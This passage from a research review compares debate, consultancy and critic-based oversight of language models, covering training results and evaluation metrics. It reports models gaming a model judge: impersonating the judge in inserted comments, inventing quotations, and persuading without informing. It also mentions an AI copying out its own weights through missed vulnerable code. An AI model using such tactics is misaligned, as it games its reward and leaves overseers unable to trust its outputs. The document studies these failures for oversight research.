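Arnesen and colleagues used the HARD questions about QuALITY stories, again with two options each. The advisors were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, adapted to read texts as long as the stories. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. Consultants wrote two speeches for their assigned answer. The judge was the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo described earlier, and it asked no questions.

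Fine-tuning the judge made the baseline harder to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be at most 60% accurate, by the ceiling derived earlier.

The researchers first trained the models to imitate speeches from the earlier human and GPT-4 debates and consultancies. They then trained the debater by self-play, in which it argues against a copy of itself. On each question they picked one side as the target, and whenever the target spoke, it wrote two versions of its speech. Two openings, each with two follow-ups, made four complete debates. At the end of each debate, the judge gave its confidence in the target's answer, and an opening's score was the average over the two debates that contained it. This gave three pairs of speeches to compare, one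 of openings and two of follow-ups, so 1,252 questions argued from both sides gave 7,512 pairs. The consultant went through the same process without an opponent.

The researchers fed these pairs into a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. The standard form records only which output was better. Theirs also used the size of the difference. If two speeches led to judge confidences r₁ and r₂, training aimed for the model to prefer the first with probability

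1/(1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where γ was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. A debate speech that ended in 0.80 confidence instead of 0.60 therefore had a target of about 80%, while one that ended in 0.80 instead of 0.78 had a target of about 53%. The correct answer played no part in the reward, so any gain in judge accuracy was a by-product of learning to persuade.

All three consultancy conditions used the same consultant model, and its training rewarded it only for convincing a judge who heard no one else. Ensembled and double consultancy changed only how its speeches were judged.

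### What the judge scored

The researchers used 433 questions to test versions of each model saved at successive stages of training. Both models improved at what training rewarded. The debater's expected win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the share of consultants that the judge believed rose from 36% to about 50%.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over training | Effect of training | What it adds to the row above |
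|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | No clear change | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | No clear change | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | No clear change | Side-by-side comparison |
| Debate | 77% | +4 points (p < 10⁻⁶) | Replies, and training against an opponent |

Double consultancy closed about seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. The figures are averages over training, so they don't show how debate got ahead. If debate's four-point rise was steady, judge accuracy with debate went from roughly 75% to 79%, which would mean untrained debaters were no more useful to the judge than a pair of consultants.

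The consultant became more convincing but not more informative. Overall belief in consultants rose by 14 points while judge accuracy stayed about the same, so belief in honest and dishonest consultants must have risen by about 14 points each.

Their speeches suggest why. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the untrained one, while the fully trained consultant quoted 70% fewer than its untrained version, though that drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first speech, although it was told to add new material. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. Success with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with success with GPT-4o for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so consultants seem to have learned partly what appealed to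 one particular judge.

The researchers also split the questions by difficulty. They called a question easy if the debate model, before self-play, chose to defend the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| Protocol | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
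| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate and double consultancy did equally well on easy questions. Nearly all of debate's remaining lead came from the hard third of questions, where the model had leaned towards the false answer. Supervisors most need help on those questions, so a small average lead could matter more than its size suggests.

### Is the last step due to rebuttal?

The gap between double consultancy and debate reflects two differences. Debaters can answer each other, and they have also trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues separated these by training additional models to give only one speech. With one speech each, advisors cannot reply to each other, so a debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy, and only the advisors' training differs.

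At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. In the second half, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. The judge was as accurate with one-speech debates as with two-speech ones, so the chance to reply didn't measurably improve accuracy.

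The rest of debate's lead in this experiment therefore seems to come from training. A debater earns a high reward only if its case looks better than the rival case beside it, whereas a consultant earns one if the judge believes its case on its own. If repeating a claim confidently makes a judge more likely to believe it, whether or not it is true, a consultant gains from learning to do this. A debater gains less if the rival speech has real evidence, because the judge sees the contrast. On this reading, even the last two points of the lead come from hearing both sides, but indirectly, through the advisors' training.

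The two-point gap is uncertain. The breakdown by difficulty puts it nearer 1.5 points, which is six or seven questions out of 433. If the two protocols led to different verdicts on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the gap for one pair of models would be about 1.9 points. Averaging over several stages of training removes only some of the noise, because every stage uses the same questions. The tests that Arnesen and colleagues report cover the effect of training and the one-speech experiment. Of these, the one-speech experiment is the better evidence that an opponent adds anything.

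Even the very small p-value for debate training needs careful interpretation. A gain of four points is about 17 questions. With one verdict per question, the p-value would be about 0.000015 even if every changed verdict went the right way, and the reported p-value is smaller than that. It must therefore rest on several judgments of each question, which are weaker evidence about new questions than the same number of judgments on different questions.

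The design may also have put double consultancy at a disadvantage. The judge had learned from transcripts of debates and single consultancies, so pairs of independent cases were new to it, and the consultants had no training in doing well in a comparison. Double consultancy might do even better with both problems fixed.

Rebuttal may still matter, since Llama 3 8B is a weak debater. Arnesen and colleagues print one debate about why a family is travelling. One debater says that they are missionaries hoping to colonise planets, and the other says that they want to make money. Each quotes a family member, then spends its second speech claiming that the other misread the quotation. A judge could have seen most of this by comparing the quotations. The researchers found little evidence that such exchanges affected verdicts, but they could not tell whether the debaters' replies were poor or the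 judge ignored good ones. Replies seem to matter more with stronger advisors. In the 2023 and 2024 studies, failing to answer the opponent was a recurring reason why honest debaters lost.

### What the missing questions change

In the New York study, a judge could ask a lone consultant for the passage that might disprove its case. Arnesen and colleagues' judge could not, so their single consultancy gave the judge less help than the original did. Adding a second consultant partly makes up for this, because it volunteers evidence the judge would otherwise have had to ask for. A judge who could ask questions may therefore have already had some of the seven points that double consultancy gained. If so, the experiment overstates how much hearing both sides would help a judge who can cross-examine.

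Letting judges ask questions could shrink or widen debate's lead over double consultancy. A judge in a double consultancy could put one consultant's evidence to the other, creating a rebuttal without a debate and shrinking the lead. A judge in a debate could direct the debaters to the point in dispute, which might make their replies more useful. Khan and colleagues' null result for interactive debates suggests that this benefit is small. Elasky and colleagues left out judge questions after early tests found no significant effect, but their judges could already see the whole problem, so there was no hidden passage to ask for.

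### Does rebuttal help in later experiments?

Many researchers still use only one consultant. Carro and colleagues followed the 2023 design in October 2026, as Rahman and colleagues had in 2025. Debate's lead among the people in their study could therefore come entirely from hearing a case for each answer. Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both sides but had no debate condition for comparison.

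In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, judges did worse after a debate than after reading two models' independent arguments. Elasky and colleagues tested the value of further replies by removing every speech after the critic's opening message. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94–99% of questions.

Elasky and colleagues' finding differs from Arnesen and colleagues'. Elasky and colleagues' critic reads the solution before writing, so its opening message is already a rebuttal. Their result shows that one response to the answer was enough without further argument about that response, but not that an independent case for another answer would have done as well. Their two-consultant condition doesn't show this either, because both consultants could defend the same wrong solution and the judge gave a separate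 verdict on each, whereas in Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy one of the two cases is always for the correct answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) examined what replies add during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward instead of a person. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems by convincing a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answers were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. This is close to Roger's trained open consultancy, because the model chose its own answer and earned reward when the judge believed it. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, a role in which it earned more when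 the judge rejected the solution.

In the baseline, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model.

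When the judge picked the better of two solutions to the same problem without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The two solutions were separate attempts by one model and could agree, so the judge might not hear both sides. Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy guaranteed that the judge heard both sides only because the experimenters knew the correct answer and assigned it to one of the consultants. A supervisor who doesn't know the answer can't do this, but can always ask a critic to attack whatever answer the model gives.

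Kenton and colleagues also let the solver reply to the critic. In early runs with the ordinary judge, the reply gave no advantage. They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The weakened judge was most accurate when it saw the solution, critique and reply, less accurate without the reply, and least accurate with the solution alone. With the reply, it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge had been with a critique.

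With the weakened judge and no reply from the solver, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the question. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply, and its verdicts were more accurate.

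## Is judge accuracy the right score for a consultancy?

Most comparisons so far measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this is the wrong measure if the purpose of oversight is to train honest models. In training, the judge's verdict is the advisor's reward, so the advisor moves towards whatever is rewarded more. The researchers therefore measure how much more reward an advisor gets for defending the true answer than for defending the false one. They call this the agent score difference, and they used it in a 2025 conference workshop paper to compare debate, consultancy and two simpler baselines.

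### What honesty earns

Their example OpenTrust shows that a judge can be accurate without giving the model any incentive to be honest. The judge believes whatever answer the model chooses, so it is right as often as the model is, but the model would receive exactly the same reward for defending a false answer. Further training on this judge's verdicts would do nothing to keep the model honest.

To define the measure, let u be the probability the judge gives the true answer after an advisor has defended it, and v the probability the judge gives the false answer after the same advisor has defended that one. If the advisor's reward is the logarithm of the probability on its own answer, then

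agent score difference = log u − log v

averaged over questions. The earlier judge, who gave 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, produces a difference of 0.29 with natural logarithms. An advisor facing this judge does better by telling the truth, although the judge is right only half the time when an experimenter assigns the answers.

| Judge's response to the consultant | u | v | Judge accuracy | Agent score difference |
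|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| Finds the truth more convincing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.29 |
| Finds the falsehood more convincing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | −0.29 |
| Believes the truth and doubts the falsehood | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.39 |

The first three judges have the same accuracy, but they would give an advisor different incentives in training. The first gives the advisor no reason to prefer either answer, the second rewards honesty, and the third rewards lying.

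### Why accuracy works for debate

In a debate where both sides speak at the same time, one transcript contains both cases and the judge's two probabilities add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer probability p, the honest debater receives log p and the dishonest one log(1 − p). The difference, log(p/(1 − p)), is positive exactly when p is above one half, which is also when the judge is right. Counting correct verdicts therefore also counts the questions on which the honest debater scores higher.

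Consultancy breaks this link because u and v come from separate sessions and need not add up to 1. The advisor does better by being honest whenever u is larger than v, while accuracy depends on whether each is above or below 0.5. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier studies were wrong to compare debate accuracy with consultancy accuracy, because debate accuracy reflects the advisor's incentives and consultancy accuracy may not.

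Calling judge accuracy "incorrect" is too strong for experiments that assign consultants the right and wrong answers equally often. Accuracy in those experiments is ½ + ½(h − d), where h and d are the shares of honest and dishonest consultants that the judge believes. If a consultant earned one point for being believed and nothing otherwise, h − d would be the agent score difference, so accuracy already measures how much more honesty earns than dishonesty under that reward. It doesn't measure how strongly the judge believed each consultant.

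Which version is better depends on the reward developers would use. Reward models in RLHF give graded scores, which favours the new measure. Even a judge who can only say yes or no can supply a graded reward. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight verdicts on each solution, and a solution that got six yes verdicts earned 0.75.

Khan and colleagues had come close to the same idea in 2024. Besides an overall rating, they gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, and called the gap between these two the advantage of arguing for the truth. By their formula, an honest debater rated 200 points above its dishonest copy wins about 76% of the time. For consultants, they plotted win rates separately for right and wrong answers instead of calculating ratings, and averaged the judge's accuracy over the two.

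### Doing without a guess about lying

To calculate accuracy, an experimenter has to decide how often the consultant defends the wrong answer, and that choice can reverse the ranking of judges, as it did in the earlier comparison. The agent score difference does not depend on this frequency, because the experimenter has the consultant defend each answer to the same question once and subtracts one reward from the other. The judge who always believes the consultant gets zero, whatever share of real consultants would have lied.

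Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report an expected score for the judge, which requires an assumption about how often the advisor lies. They weight the two sessions by how inclined the advisor would be to argue each side, rather than assuming it lies half the time.

The agent score difference still depends on a choice of scale. If a judge's probabilities for honest and dishonest consultants rise from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.99 and 0.97, the gap grows in Fabien Roger's log-odds. With logarithms of the probabilities, it falls from 0.12 to 0.02, so a consultant gains little by being honest. The difference also depends on how trusting the judge is in general. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give a difference of 0.69, while 0.8 and 0.6 give only 0.29, although a sceptical judge and a trusting one might tell truth from falsehood equally well.

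The average difference can also look good when lying scores higher on some questions. If the judge gives 0.8 and 0.6 on nine questions and the reverse on a tenth, the average difference is 0.23, but an advisor that can recognise the tenth question will score higher by lying on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work look at the worst cases. Their example is a single piece of vulnerable code that the overseer misses and that lets an AI system copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

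### Debate, consultancy and "Propaganda" on school mathematics

They tried the measure on 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each one by brainstorming mistakes, drafting at least three wrong solutions and keeping the most convincing. They asked it for misunderstandings, such as reading "4 more than last time" as if last time had been 4 more, rather than slips in addition, which an advisor with a calculator would not make.

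The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that saw the whole problem and had to reply with only the letter or symbol of its answer. The researchers used five advisor set-ups: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one, because it used tools unreliably. They added the calculator to create a new kind of gap between advisor and judge, but the gap was probably small because a calculator can't show which reading of a problem is right.

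The experiment compared four kinds of oversight. The judge could answer alone, read a debate, question a consultant, or read one argument for an assigned answer and decide without asking anything. The last arrangement, called Propaganda, is meant to model RLHF, where a rater normally reads an output and scores it without a conversation.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Judge's expected score |
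|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

These figures use Brier scores with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Differences can exceed 1 only if the researchers added the squared errors for both answers, which makes 2 the largest possible difference. If a judge's probabilities add up to 1 and the judge gives the true answer probability p, the difference is 4p − 2. The judge alone therefore gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%, and the judge of a debate gave it 84% to 86%.

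Debate came first, but by only three to five percentage points over no advisor. Based on the two figures for the judge alone, its result has an estimated standard error of about 0.11 with 100 questions. Debate's lead of 0.13 to 0.19 is not much larger, though comparing the two on the same questions is somewhat more precise than this suggests. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call for more questions.

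Propaganda and the judge alone scored about the same, so one argument from a stronger model did not increase the advisor's incentive to be honest. Consultancy scored far below both, and the gap was much too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Its expected judge scores were also below −0.5, the score a judge would get by always saying 50–50. Human judges in two earlier studies, after the New York consultancies and after those about COVID-19, also did worse than they would have by always saying 50–50.

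Although Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider accuracy unfair to consultancy, consultancy trailed debate by even more on their own measure than it usually does on accuracy. Still, in all four versions, an advisor would on average have earned a little more by telling the truth.

They also looked at whether more capable advisors gained more from honesty, and concluded that they did in debate but not in consultancy. The gain trended upward with capability in all four versions of debate. In consultancy, it trended downward when the judge opened the conversation and upward when the consultant did. The steepest rise was in Propaganda. Each trend line is based on only five advisor set-ups, two of which differ from two others only by a calculator, so none of this is strong evidence.

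### Did the questions do the damage?

Consultancy and Propaganda both give the judge one advisor and one side of the case, and the obvious difference is that a consultancy judge asks questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute consultancy's low score to the questions, suggesting that a judge who converses with the advisor becomes easier to manipulate. If they are right, the New York study may have weakened its consultancy baseline by letting judges ask questions, which was supposed to make it stronger.

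If questioning causes the harm, more questioning should cause more harm. Going from two turns to four lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.28 when the judge spoke first, and from 0.35 to 0.33 when the consultant did. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small compared with the drop of almost 0.9 from Propaganda to even the shortest consultancies. Most of the harm either occurred within a single exchange or came from something other than the number of questions.

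One possible explanation is the wording of the advisors' instructions, which differed between the two arrangements. The Propaganda advisor received the same prompt as a debater, with instructions to argue as well as it could for its assigned answer and to look for a plausible reading of the problem that would make the answer right. The prompt also mentioned an opponent who would argue the other side, although Propaganda has none. The consultant's prompt described it as someone trying to convince a judge and added that neither its answer nor its arguments had to be correct, which permits lying much more explicitly. Models trained to be honest often argue half-heartedly for false answers, and Khan and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt can alter how often they admit that the answer is false. If the consultant's prompt made it a better liar, v would rise and the agent score difference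 would fall without the questions having any effect.

An experimenter could easily separate the two explanations with either of two tests that the published comparison does not include. One is to give both advisors the consultant's prompt. The other is to keep the conversation but replace the judge's questions with a neutral request to continue.

The judge also had little to gain by asking questions on this task. The New York judges asked for passages that the consultant was hiding, but GPT-4o-mini could already see the whole problem. It needed to work through the calculation, and it had no room to do so before giving its verdict. The prompt for asking questions told it to be as brief as possible and warned that the consultant might be dishonest. A weak judge with an easy problem, an instruction to be brief and nothing to uncover will probably only get the same argument reworded. A stronger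 judge, or one that can write out its own solution first, might use the same conversation quite differently, but the benchmark had only one judge.

Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in people when they reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which participants used a chat assistant to answer questions. On the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, participants who had more than one turn of conversation were significantly less likely to answer correctly, and a replication showed the same pattern. Manipulation is a possible explanation but not the likeliest, because the assistant was not defending an assigned answer. People also presumably keep asking when they are unsure, and those are the questions they would most often have got wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants did well mainly by answering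 what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

### Has later work repeated the result?

None of the later studies discussed here compares a questioned consultant with an unquestioned one under identical prompts. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both found that questioning a consultant did not make people more accurate, but neither had a condition in which the judge read a single argument and decided. Elasky and colleagues let judges ask questions in a preliminary test and saw no significant effect. In their main experiments, a consultant's explanations of the puzzles led judges to approve more wrong solutions, so one-sided argument can mislead judges who ask no questions. In Khan and colleagues' story experiments, model judges became more accurate in longer consultancies, which contain more questions.

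The measure itself has not been adopted much more widely. Recchia and colleagues mention the criticism of consultancy and the proposed metric, but report accuracy and the probabilities people gave. Carro and colleagues cite the benchmark only as an example of a tool-based capability gap. They prefer to compare models by their general benchmark results, and they score their judges by accuracy before and after each session.

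Other researchers have addressed the worry behind OpenTrust differently. Elasky and colleagues scored their judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. It accounts for all four outcomes, right and wrong answers accepted and rejected, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

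These choices suit experiments in which the advisor produces its own answer. To calculate an agent score difference, the same advisor must defend both the true and the false answer to a question, so the experimenter must know the answer and the advisor must be willing to lie on request. When a model solves a problem, it argues only for its own answer, so there is no second score to subtract. An experimenter could ask it to argue for the other answer too, but would then be measuring instructed lies again.

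Training tests more directly what the agent score difference is supposed to predict, and it shows that a single measurement can become outdated. The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment resembles Propaganda, except that the model chooses its own answer. After the model learned to exploit the judge, its reward kept rising while the judge's accuracy and correlation with the truth both fell. A score difference measured at the start would not have shown this, so researchers who use one would have to measure it again as the model learns.

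Kenton and colleagues also started some training runs with a prompt intended to make the model misaligned, which roughly tests whether the reward for honesty can outweigh an instruction to be dishonest. Accuracy rose despite the prompt both with and without a critic, though it peaked higher with one. When the researchers weakened the judge further, only the model trained without a critic learned to exploit it, and it did so very quickly.
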